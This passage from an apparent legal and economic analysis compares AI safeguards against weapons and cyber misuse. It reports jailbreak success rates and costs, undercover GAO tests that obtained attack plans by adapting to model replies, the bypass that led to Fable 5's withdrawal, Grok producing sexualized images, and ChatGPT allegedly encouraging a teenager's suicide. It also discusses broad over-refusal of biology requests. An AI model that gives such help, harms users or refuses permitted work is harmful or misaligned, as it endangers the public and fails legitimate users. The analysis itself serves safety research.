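| Domain | Blocked: GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Blocked: Grok 4.5 | Cost of a jailbreak: Gemini | Cost of a jailbreak: Grok |
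|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 1% | 1% | 39% | $307 | $102 |
| Biological | 90% | 99% | 82% | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11% | 0% | 6% | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | 8% | 0% | 0% | $316 | $164 |
| Cyber | 88% | 0% | 0% | $581 | $206 |

In biology, every service blocked most plain requests before the model replied, and testers found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Google and SpaceXAI could evidently build protection that withstood this test, but they had not extended it to the other domains. Blocking plain requests only partly explains which models withstood the attacks. In chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 1 percent of plain requests and still withstood them, perhaps because of its training or a later check, while Grok blocked 39 percent and was the cheapest to break.

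Grok's safeguards improved unevenly between versions. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, and none were for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one or more, and random search found more in total. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had none in any domain. Grok's record is a reason to test every new version, which SB 3444 would not always have required.

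FAR.AI used its attacks to develop a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which later proposals could adopt as a legal minimum. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily found attack of the listed kinds reliably gets help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues require only defenses that several developers already use and have described publicly. They regard failing the standard as proof of weak security, but they don't take a pass as proof that security is strong.

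Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so it is not a complete outsider. However, a separate ranking by F5, which sells security products, agrees with FAR.AI on the most and least secure models. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) placed Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last in August.

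An attacker can switch to the model with the weakest safeguards. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested. A jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore protect the public only from harms that attackers could not cause with a less protected model.

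### Attackers who keep talking

FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running them against so many requests would have cost too much. This is a large omission, since such attacks beat most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might do worse against them.

The networking company Cisco measured part of this difference on 15 closed commercial models. According to *Proprietary Problems*, attacks succeeded 2 to 65 percent of the time in single messages, depending on the model, and 8 to 88 percent of the time in longer conversations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the rate rose from 18.1 to 73.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.7 to 24.7 percent for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic's models had the smallest increases. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who compared them on single messages might have picked the wrong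 one.

These conversations can succeed even in biology, where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. The two findings are compatible because a model can give one dangerous answer even if no single jailbreak works on three quarters of all requests.

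The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested commercial models undercover in the spring of 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, describes how each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or by suspending an account. The investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged them feasible. The platforms had assembled existing information in hours instead of weeks or months.

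*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the full report. The investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and succeeded only when they improvised in response to the platforms' replies. A test using only the prewritten prompts would have given every company a perfect score. OpenAI later reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy. A company could truthfully report that 99 percent of the responses were acceptable, even though the conversation as a whole gave the investigators a usable plan. The companies have changed their products since the test, and GAO did not reveal which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the platforms.

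The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to bypass a model's safeguards. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. The experts needed about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. FAR.AI later found a similar pattern in Gemini and Grok. The institute's experts still bypassed the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of expert work are a more realistic measure than dollars spent on random search, but the figures date from December 2025 and are weak evidence of how long attackers without the institute's experience would need.

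Davies also compared the models' resistance with their scores on capability tests and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance). He attributed the improvement to engineering investment. If he is right, building more capable models will not by itself give developers robust safeguards, and robustness depends heavily on how much they choose to invest in it.

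The security company Gray Swan has tested models released since FAR.AI's test, using chemical and biological benchmarks that include attacks over several turns. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had rates of 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon had rates of 5.7 and 6.2 percent. These rates are low, but if attempts were independent, 50 of them would break Astra's chemical safeguards about half the time and Neon's about 95 percent of the time.

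Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models whose names it hides. In its November contest, which covered 24 models, 0.3 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4 percent against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants can adapt their attacks as they go, and success rates still differed widely, so the wide spread FAR.AI found between models was not just a result of using fixed attacks.

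### Testing Fable 5 before its launch

Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a company testing its safeguards before release. The model's main protection is a set of classifiers that flag requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. The older Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests instead. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outside participants in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside red teams also found none on long tasks where the model acts as an agent. An unnamed partner sent harmful cyber requests in single messages, both plainly and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

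The UK AI Security Institute was the exception, making progress toward a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing, as Anthropic disclosed in the same announcement. Anthropic thinks such jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone can use them at scale. It keeps customers' traffic for 30 days partly for that purpose. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had withdrawn and restored it, and its clean result is useful outside support for Anthropic's claims.

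Part of this protection comes from blocking broadly. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the older model, and acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. It estimated that they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but biologists would have encountered them much more often than people in unrelated fields. FAR.AI did not test harmless requests, so its leaderboard does not penalize models for blocking them. Broad blocking can hinder people who protect the public. Constantin reported that AI safeguards had blocked the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

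Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), a ranking published on December 1, is meant to correct this. It combines a model's refusal rate on harmful requests with its rate of answering harmless ones about the same subjects, giving more weight to refusals. One of its five tests checks whether refusals hold under common attacks. The combined score helps a business choose a model, but a court would need the separate results, because high scores on the other tests could offset failures under attack.

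### Differences among firms under the same law

These tests show that outsiders can measure how well safeguards work, and at modest cost. They also give a rough idea of how many attacks a test would need, which depends heavily on the tester's skill. In the invented example, a performance test changed the developer's choice only if weak products passed it less than 62.5 percent of the time. Of the random attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8 percent were universal jailbreaks, so a test of 20 would find none, and Gemini would pass, about 70 percent of the time, which is too often. It would pass about 40 percent of the time with 50 random attacks, and less than 5 percent of the time with only five of the expert's attacks.

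Several things limit what outsiders can learn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers' usage policies forbid probing for harmful answers, that legal protections for security research may not cover jailbreaks, and that confidentiality agreements keep some findings from the public. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues say is one reason reliable testing before release has become harder. They worry that tests will miss dangerous abilities. Tests of refusals could have the same problem if models are more cautious when they recognize a red-team exercise than they would be with a real user.

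It is harder to say why the four companies differ so much. When FAR.AI tested their models, all four faced roughly the same American tort law, and no AI shield in force protected any of them from private lawsuits over misuse. Shields therefore cannot explain why Gemini and Grok were weak. Ordinary liability did not prevent the weakness either, even though Google and SpaceXAI were open to negligence claims. Victims may recover damages too rarely to make robust safeguards worth their cost, as in one version of the invented example, or the companies may simply differ in priorities or experience.

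Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July. Bengio and colleagues add that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Most such measures were voluntary. So at least two developers built protection well beyond refusals when no liability shield rewarded them for it. Tests of finished products cannot show whether they would have spent as much if refusals alone had protected them from lawsuits.

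## Safeguard failures in public use and in court

Three cases give some idea of how companies react when their safeguards fail in public, which red-team results don't show because they describe finished products. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 over a reported bypass. Earlier that year, xAI faced an outcry because Grok was making sexualized images of real people. OpenAI is defending a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, the teenager mentioned earlier, and its defense relies partly on the crisis messages that ChatGPT showed him. None of these companies had an AI liability shield, but OpenAI's defense would work much like one if courts accepted it.

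### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyberdefense. On June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

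The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Bove also cited a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

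Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things, which would mean the bypass gave attackers no new capability. In its tests, many of these models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried on the exploit, even the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

An attack success rate cannot capture this point, because it measures only whether a bypass works. The added danger is

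chance of harm with the bypassed model − chance of harm with other available tools

Suppose a hacker has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a hospital's network with tools anyone can get. If Fable 5's help would leave that chance at 5 percent, even a bypass that works every time adds no danger. If its help would raise the chance to 25 percent, a bypass that works one time in ten adds 2 percentage points to the hacker's chance.

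Anthropic's reply is more convincing about the examples in the Amazon report than about the technique. The weaker models matched what the researchers obtained, but someone using the same technique on harder targets might have obtained more. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong interest in that conclusion while its product was off the market. Anthropic's argument would also make a poor general rule for courts, because every developer with weak safeguards could excuse them by pointing to another developer's model.

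Anthropic also said that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak may get through this safety margin without reaching anything dangerous, and the company said that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were of this kind. It considers a jailbreak more serious if it unlocks a specific harmful behavior, and most serious if it is universal. It has proposed an industry scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are. The Amazon finding is therefore compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in July.

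Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers a single attack that the company already knew about, and Nasr and colleagues' tests of adaptive attacks suggest it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a variation. Someone who kept trying might still get the original technique to work, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

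CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong." Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the phrase, but it was summarizing Anthropic's announcement, so it is not independent confirmation. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, the government may have shut down the model because a bypass existed, without first establishing how serious it was. This would be a presence condition in reverse, with any bypass, however harmless, counting against the developer.

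On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to future models and their safeguards, to share significant jailbreaks quickly, and to assign staff to joint research. It also opened a program for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks. According to Bove, Anthropic had a commercial motive to cooperate, because it had recently filed for a stock market listing and the risk that the government could switch off its products would worry investors.

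### Blocking harmless requests under pressure

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A regulator that can shut down a product over one bypass gives developers a strong reason to over-refuse. In the earlier model of incentives, developers had no such reason because they needed only enough refusals to qualify for the shield.

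Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Answering it costs the developer C if it is harmful and earns V if it is harmless. The developer will block the request if

p × C > (1 − p) × V, or p > V/(V + C)

If V is $1 and C is $99, the developer blocks any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being harmful. If the threat of a shutdown raises C to $999, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. Most of the additional blocked requests will be harmless, and the loss falls on the people who sent them. A better classifier can block fewer harmless requests by distinguishing them more accurately from harmful ones.

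The export controls cannot explain all of Fable 5's over-refusal, because the model was already very restrictive at launch. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards, and it set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives an extreme example from the day after the launch, when the question "What is protein?" sent the user to a weaker model. Fable 5 soon answered that question normally.

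Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains why the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and dangerous requests can look like ordinary research. For example, researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Broad blocking let programmers and other users have the model sooner, but made it less useful to biologists.

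Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In the company's tests, the system passed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Users can now get help from Fable 5 with lab results, symptoms and classroom biology. The system still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a toxicology student asking how a gas damages the lungs might still get the weaker model. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no attack success rates before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection.

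Public criticism also led Anthropic to change a safeguard that users could not see. The company had planned to quietly weaken Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing competing language models, and disclosed this on page 13 of a technical document. Critics objected to the secrecy, including Dean Ball, who proposed the private certifiers described earlier. By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had agreed to openly redirect these users to Opus 4.8. Visible refusals are therefore useful even when they are easy to bypass, because they tell honest users that they are not getting the model's best answer.

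### Grok's images of real people

In early 2026, journalists, regulators and advocacy groups documented that users could give Grok a photo of a real person and get back a sexualized image in which the person appeared undressed. The targets included private individuals, public figures and some people who were or appeared to be minors. Louk (2026) argues in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges* that Grok differed from earlier "nudification" websites because it was built into the social network X. Users could take a photo from X, have Grok alter it and post the result on the same site.

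xAI's written rules already banned this. Its acceptable use policy, in effect since January 2025, prohibited pornographic depictions of people's likenesses and the sexualization of children. Louk, a deputy city attorney in San Francisco, identifies the gap between these rules and Grok's behavior as a key source of the problem. A shield that required only a published policy would have protected xAI throughout the episode. Grok also allowed users to make what xAI called "spicy" content, so its safeguards had to separate permitted sexual images from forbidden ones, which is harder than blocking them all.

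In January, after days of public anger, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. Louk cites a *Wired* report that Grok was still producing the images and that people could still make harmful content in its separate app and on its website. Critics said the company had put the abuse behind a paywall instead of stopping it.

The paywall may have reduced the number of images, since fewer people could make them on X and payment details make users easier to identify. But it did not make Grok better at recognizing a forbidden request. The fact that some images still got through shows only that the restriction was incomplete. To measure the effect of such a restriction, testers would have to submit the same photographs and requests before and after it, both on X and in the app.

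California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14. Later that month he sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, which cited possible violations of civil and criminal law and demanded that the company stop creating and distributing the images. He had not announced any findings when Louk's article appeared in the spring. Several victims also sued. California had strengthened their position in 2025 by amending its law on intimate images to cover websites that generate them. The law allows damages of up to $150,000.

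xAI's policy would satisfy only part of the safe harbor in Utah's HB 276. A service that altered any photo a user found on X would probably not meet the requirement for a consent system. The Grok case therefore supports the drafters' decision to require more than a written ban.

The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, deals with the images after someone has posted them. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Louk notes that it protects platforms that remove material in good faith but gives no similar protection to those that refuse a request. The penalty for a violation can exceed $50,000, so platforms have reason to remove images without investigating, which is another incentive to over-refuse. Mistaken removals probably matter less here than removing real abuse quickly. The removal duty does not make image generators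 harder to misuse.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him information about methods. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, one of their claims is strict product liability, arguing that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

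OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that his full chat history showed the chatbot had not caused his death. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that, according to OpenAI, Raine said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted in his last days and weeks.

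According to TechSpot, the company also claimed that Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm and from bypassing its safety measures. Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was trying to shift the blame onto the teenager.

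The 100 messages are better evidence for OpenAI than a count of refusals would be in the case of the poisoned neighbor, because directing someone to a crisis line can help even if that person keeps talking to the chatbot, and because the messages are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused the death. But they also show that the system repeatedly detected the danger. The parents can argue that after the twentieth warning, a reasonable company would have done something other than repeat it, such as end the conversation or alert a person. As in the Tumbler Ridge case, the count also doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies.

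OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly recommends a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. A test that uses only single messages would miss this failure. The admission weakens any claim that such a failure was unforeseeable, but OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time," so the parents would need internal records to show what it knew before their son died.

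OpenAI later reported that the share of suicide-related replies meeting its standards had risen from 77 to 91 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. It also put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95 percent. If that means 5 percent of replies still fall short, a user in crisis who sends 50 messages should expect two or three bad replies. The rate of bad replies may be lower in ordinary use, since OpenAI was testing difficult cases. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for cases in which signs of risk emerge gradually.

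These changes address the weakness at issue in the lawsuit, so they were more than a display of caution. The lawsuit may have sped them up, but OpenAI had other reasons to act, including publicity about the deaths and its own knowledge of the problem.

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine case among the suits against OpenAI that the court coordinated early that year. Judge Stephen Murphy paused the suits until the court system assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026).

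By December 1, 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If the court agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims and have to prove negligence. In one of the newer suits, the father of a 15-year-old who died in April 2026 alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

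### Does a jailbreak break the chain of causation?

OpenAI's misuse argument is related to an older defense, the intervening act. A plaintiff must show that the defendant caused the harm, but a later act by someone else can break the chain of causation and leave that person responsible. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act. In the neighbor's case, the developer would argue that it built a refusal, the user deliberately got around it, and the user alone is to blame for the poisoning.

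Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares this argument to a rule in American product liability law, under which plaintiffs must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after it was put on the market. If a worker removes the guard from a saw and loses a finger, the manufacturer can argue that the saw was no longer the product it sold. The comparison fits open-weight models well, since users can retrain them to stop refusing, but it fits ChatGPT less well. Someone who jailbreaks ChatGPT by rewording a request has not altered the model the company supplied. They have only typed a message, which is the normal way to use the product.

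Krook adds that the dispute would then be about whether the developer foresaw the misuse and was negligent, and that internal tests, red-teaming or audits could show what it knew. Krook also cites a public test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which testers posed as users planning violent attacks. Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses. After results like these, a developer would struggle to argue that such requests were unforeseeable.

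A company that trains its model to refuse questions about poisonous gas has plainly expected someone to ask them, so the refusals are evidence of foresight. OpenAI argues, according to Law360, that it could not have known what the gunman in the Florida State University shooting planned. That may be true, and it matters for whether the company had a duty to warn anyone, but a developer can design a safeguard against a kind of request without knowing who will make it.

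The harder case is a developer that foresaw the misuse but added only a weak safeguard. Krook's example of negligence is a developer that foresaw a cyberattack and had no safety features. Krook's discussion is also mainly about criminal law, where courts are reluctant to punish a failure to act. If any safety feature, however weak, made the user's jailbreak an intervening act, judges would have created a presence shield without a statute.

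The invented example shows how much this could matter. Let d be the probability that a court accepts the defense whenever the user had to get past a refusal, whatever its strength. Refusals alone then cost the developer 1 + 8(1 − d) million dollars, and refusals with robust layers cost 4 + 2(1 − d). A developer with no safeguards cannot use the defense and still faces $10 million. The developer builds only refusals if

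1 + 8(1 − d) < 4 + 2(1 − d), or d > 1/2

If courts accepted the defense more than half the time, the developer would have no reason to pay for classifiers and monitoring. If courts accepted it only from developers with these robust layers, refusals alone would cost the developer $9 million, while refusals and the robust layers together would cost at most $6 million, so the developer would build both.

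This is the best reason to deny the defense to developers with weak safeguards. Safeguards against misuse exist to stop people who want to misuse the model, so a developer should not escape liability because such a person tried. But denying the defense in every case would be unfair. The UK AI Security Institute has bypassed every system it has tested, and a very careful developer should not be liable whenever a skilled team spends weeks defeating its protections. A court could consider how much effort the bypass took, whether the developer knew of the technique, and whether it had a practical way to stop it. Light rewording would then not count as an intervening act if it had already worked in the developer's own tests.

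The defense seems weaker still in Raine's case. Safeguards for suicidal users exist to protect people in his condition, who may well keep asking after the first refusal, so his persistence was part of the risk that OpenAI had set out to manage. The terms of use add little to the defense, because forbidding users to bypass safeguards doesn't make the safeguards stronger. A jury could still find that other causes contributed to his death and divide responsibility among them. Some of the coordinated cases may not have involved a bypass. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions and endorsed their suicidal thoughts, which can happen without anyone trying to defeat a safeguard.

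### How the companies responded

Publicity produced the fastest changes. Anthropic dropped its hidden restriction on AI developers by the evening after the launch, and X restricted Grok's images after days of outrage. The export controls, which cut off all access to two of Anthropic's products, led to a new classifier and new commitments to the government within 18 days. The lawsuits have been much slower, and the families are still arguing over basic legal questions more than a year after OpenAI answered the Raine complaint. Yet the most relevant safeguard improvement may be OpenAI's work on long conversations, which it did without waiting for a judgment.

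In each case, the company worked on the specific failure that had drawn attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this if outsiders can see only that failure. Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique, and X restricted the feature that people were complaining about. Six months after the Grok scandal, FAR.AI could still easily jailbreak Grok 4.5 in most of the domains it tested. The pressure over images had evidently not led the company to build strong protection everywhere, although different teams may handle image generation and weapons questions.

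These cases cannot establish a general effect. They are well known because a safeguard failed and someone powerful or persistent objected. A list like this would omit a developer that quietly strengthened its classifiers without any pressure, or one that ignored a complaint and faced no consequences. Each company also faced several pressures at once. Anthropic was dealing with the government while preparing to sell shares, and OpenAI was dealing with lawsuits, bad publicity and its own research on the problem. It is impossible to tell from one company's history which pressure mattered most, or what the company would have done without them.

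The companies also differ in ways unrelated to the pressure on them. Anthropic had invested heavily in classifiers for more than a year before the export controls, so it could train another one quickly. A company without that experience might have responded to the same order by blocking whole subjects or leaving its model off the market. A more convincing study would run the same attacks and harmless requests every month on many companies' models, and compare the companies that faced a lawsuit or an order with those that did not.

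## Older shields that credited a visible precaution

Better evidence of how firms respond to a shield comes from outside AI. American law has rewarded companies for encrypting personal data, setting up procedures against sexual harassment, and having a policy of disconnecting internet customers who repeatedly infringe copyright. Researchers have studied encryption at thousands of hospitals and harassment programs at hundreds of employers. A copyright lawsuit made public internal emails showing how little one internet provider intended to do about repeat infringers.

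### Encryption and hospital data

In the 2000s, most American states passed laws that require a company to notify people when it loses their personal data. Many of these laws exempt encrypted data, which nobody can read without a key or password, so a company that encrypts can avoid the expense and embarrassment of telling its customers. By the end of 2008, 26 states exempted all encrypted data, even if someone had obtained the key. Others, including New York and Massachusetts, did not exempt encrypted data if the key had been obtained too.

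A blanket exemption for encrypted data is a presence condition, because it applies however badly the company protects the key. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, describe a case from Troy Beaumont Hospital in Michigan. In August 2006, someone stole a laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car. The hospital had encrypted the data, but the nurse kept the username and password with the computer. Under a blanket exemption, a hospital in this position would not have to tell its patients about the theft.

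Miller and Tucker tested whether encryption reduced data loss, using annual data on 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. In an average year, 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicized breach, according to a list that volunteers at the Open Security Foundation compiled from news reports and public records requests. Among hospitals of similar size, finances and computer systems, those with encryption software were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have a publicized breach.

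A hospital with unusually valuable data has more reason to encrypt it and may also attract more thieves, so this comparison does not prove that encryption causes breaches. Miller and Tucker needed something that led hospitals to encrypt but had no other connection with breaches, and they used the blanket exemptions. States had generally passed the notification laws because of concerns about banks and retailers, so a state's decision to include an exemption probably had little to do with its hospitals. Hospitals in states that later passed a law had also lost data about as often beforehand (1.6 percent a year) as hospitals in states without one (1.9 percent).

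The researchers then estimated two equations together. One predicts whether a hospital encrypts, based on its characteristics and whether its state has a blanket exemption. The other predicts whether it has a publicized breach, based on similar characteristics and whether it encrypts. The exemption appears only in the encryption equation, and the method allows for hidden traits that affect both outcomes.

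Hospitals responded to the exemptions. In states that passed a law with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it. Where the law had no blanket exemption, the share rose from 50 to 54 percent. In the joint model, a blanket exemption made a hospital 11 percentage points more likely to encrypt, and encryption raised its yearly chance of a publicized breach by 1.5 percentage points. On these figures, an exemption in a state with 100 hospitals would lead 11 more to encrypt and add about one publicized breach every six years.

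Miller and Tucker checked this result in states where the notification law did not apply to hospitals, so an exemption should not have affected hospitals there. Among those states, encryption rose no faster where the law had an exemption than where it did not. The laws might also have made breaches easier for the volunteers to find, but the estimated effect was still 1.2 points when Miller and Tucker left out the 39 cases from official state databases. An exemption could have hidden some breaches, since hospitals no longer had to report them, but that would have made encryption look better than it was.

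The increase was clearest for fraud, which encryption does little to prevent when an employee with a password commits it. Lost equipment was also more common at hospitals with encryption in the simpler comparison, but in the joint model that result could have been due to chance. Miller and Tucker suggest that employees may be less careful with a laptop they believe is secure, and that a hospital that encrypts for legal reasons may do it less thoroughly than one that wants to protect its patients. They had no data to confirm either explanation.

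The size of the effect is doubtful. An increase of 1.5 percentage points is very large compared with an average rate of 1.9 percent, and an earlier version of the analysis, with a simpler model, gave results that Miller and Tucker call implausibly large. The survey also recorded only whether a hospital used encryption, so a hospital that encrypted one database counted the same as one that encrypted every laptop. It is safer to conclude that encryption did not visibly reduce publicized breaches than that it nearly doubled them.

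The study is good evidence that firms adopt the precautions a shield credits. It is weaker evidence for Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that firms neglect other precautions, because Miller and Tucker had no data on staff training or on controls over who could open patient files. The comparison with AI also has an important flaw, because the study counts publicized data losses rather than injured patients, and encryption may have made many of those losses harmless. A stolen laptop with unreadable data does far less damage than a chatbot that gives out a recipe for poison once the user rewords the request.

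Federal privacy rules treat encryption differently, as a measure that hospitals must take where it is reasonable and appropriate. Two tribunals disagreed over a penalty imposed under these rules on MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Texas. The hospital had told employees in a 2009 agreement that they must encrypt confidential data on portable devices, but regulators penalized it after unencrypted devices were lost and stolen. Digital Health Legal (2018) reports that an administrative judge ruled against the hospital, stressing that it had known of the danger for more than five years and had failed to carry out its own measures. A federal appeals court later threw out the $4.3 million penalty, according to Mondaq (2021), whose account emphasizes the written agreement and the hospital's attempts to put encryption in place.

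### Procedures against harassment

In 1998, the Supreme Court created a shield for employers in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. An employer can defend itself against a claim that a supervisor harassed an employee if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. The defense is unavailable if the supervisor fired or demoted the employee or took similar official action against them. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Dobbin and Kalev (2020) describe the rulings as a way for companies to protect themselves, at a time when training and grievance procedures seemed good for everyone.

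"Reasonable care" could be a performance condition if judges asked whether the procedures worked. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) studied how judges treated such procedures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned a procedure, such as an antiharassment policy, whether the judge considered it relevant, and whether the judge inferred, without examining whether it was adequate, that the employer had not discriminated. This last step, which they call deference, became more common over the period.

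Edelman and colleagues explain the trend as a loop between companies and courts. Discrimination law is vague, so employers adopt procedures to show that they take it seriously. The procedures spread until they seem normal, and lawyers and judges start to treat having them as complying with the law. The same could happen with the industry-standards factor in Utah's HB 276.

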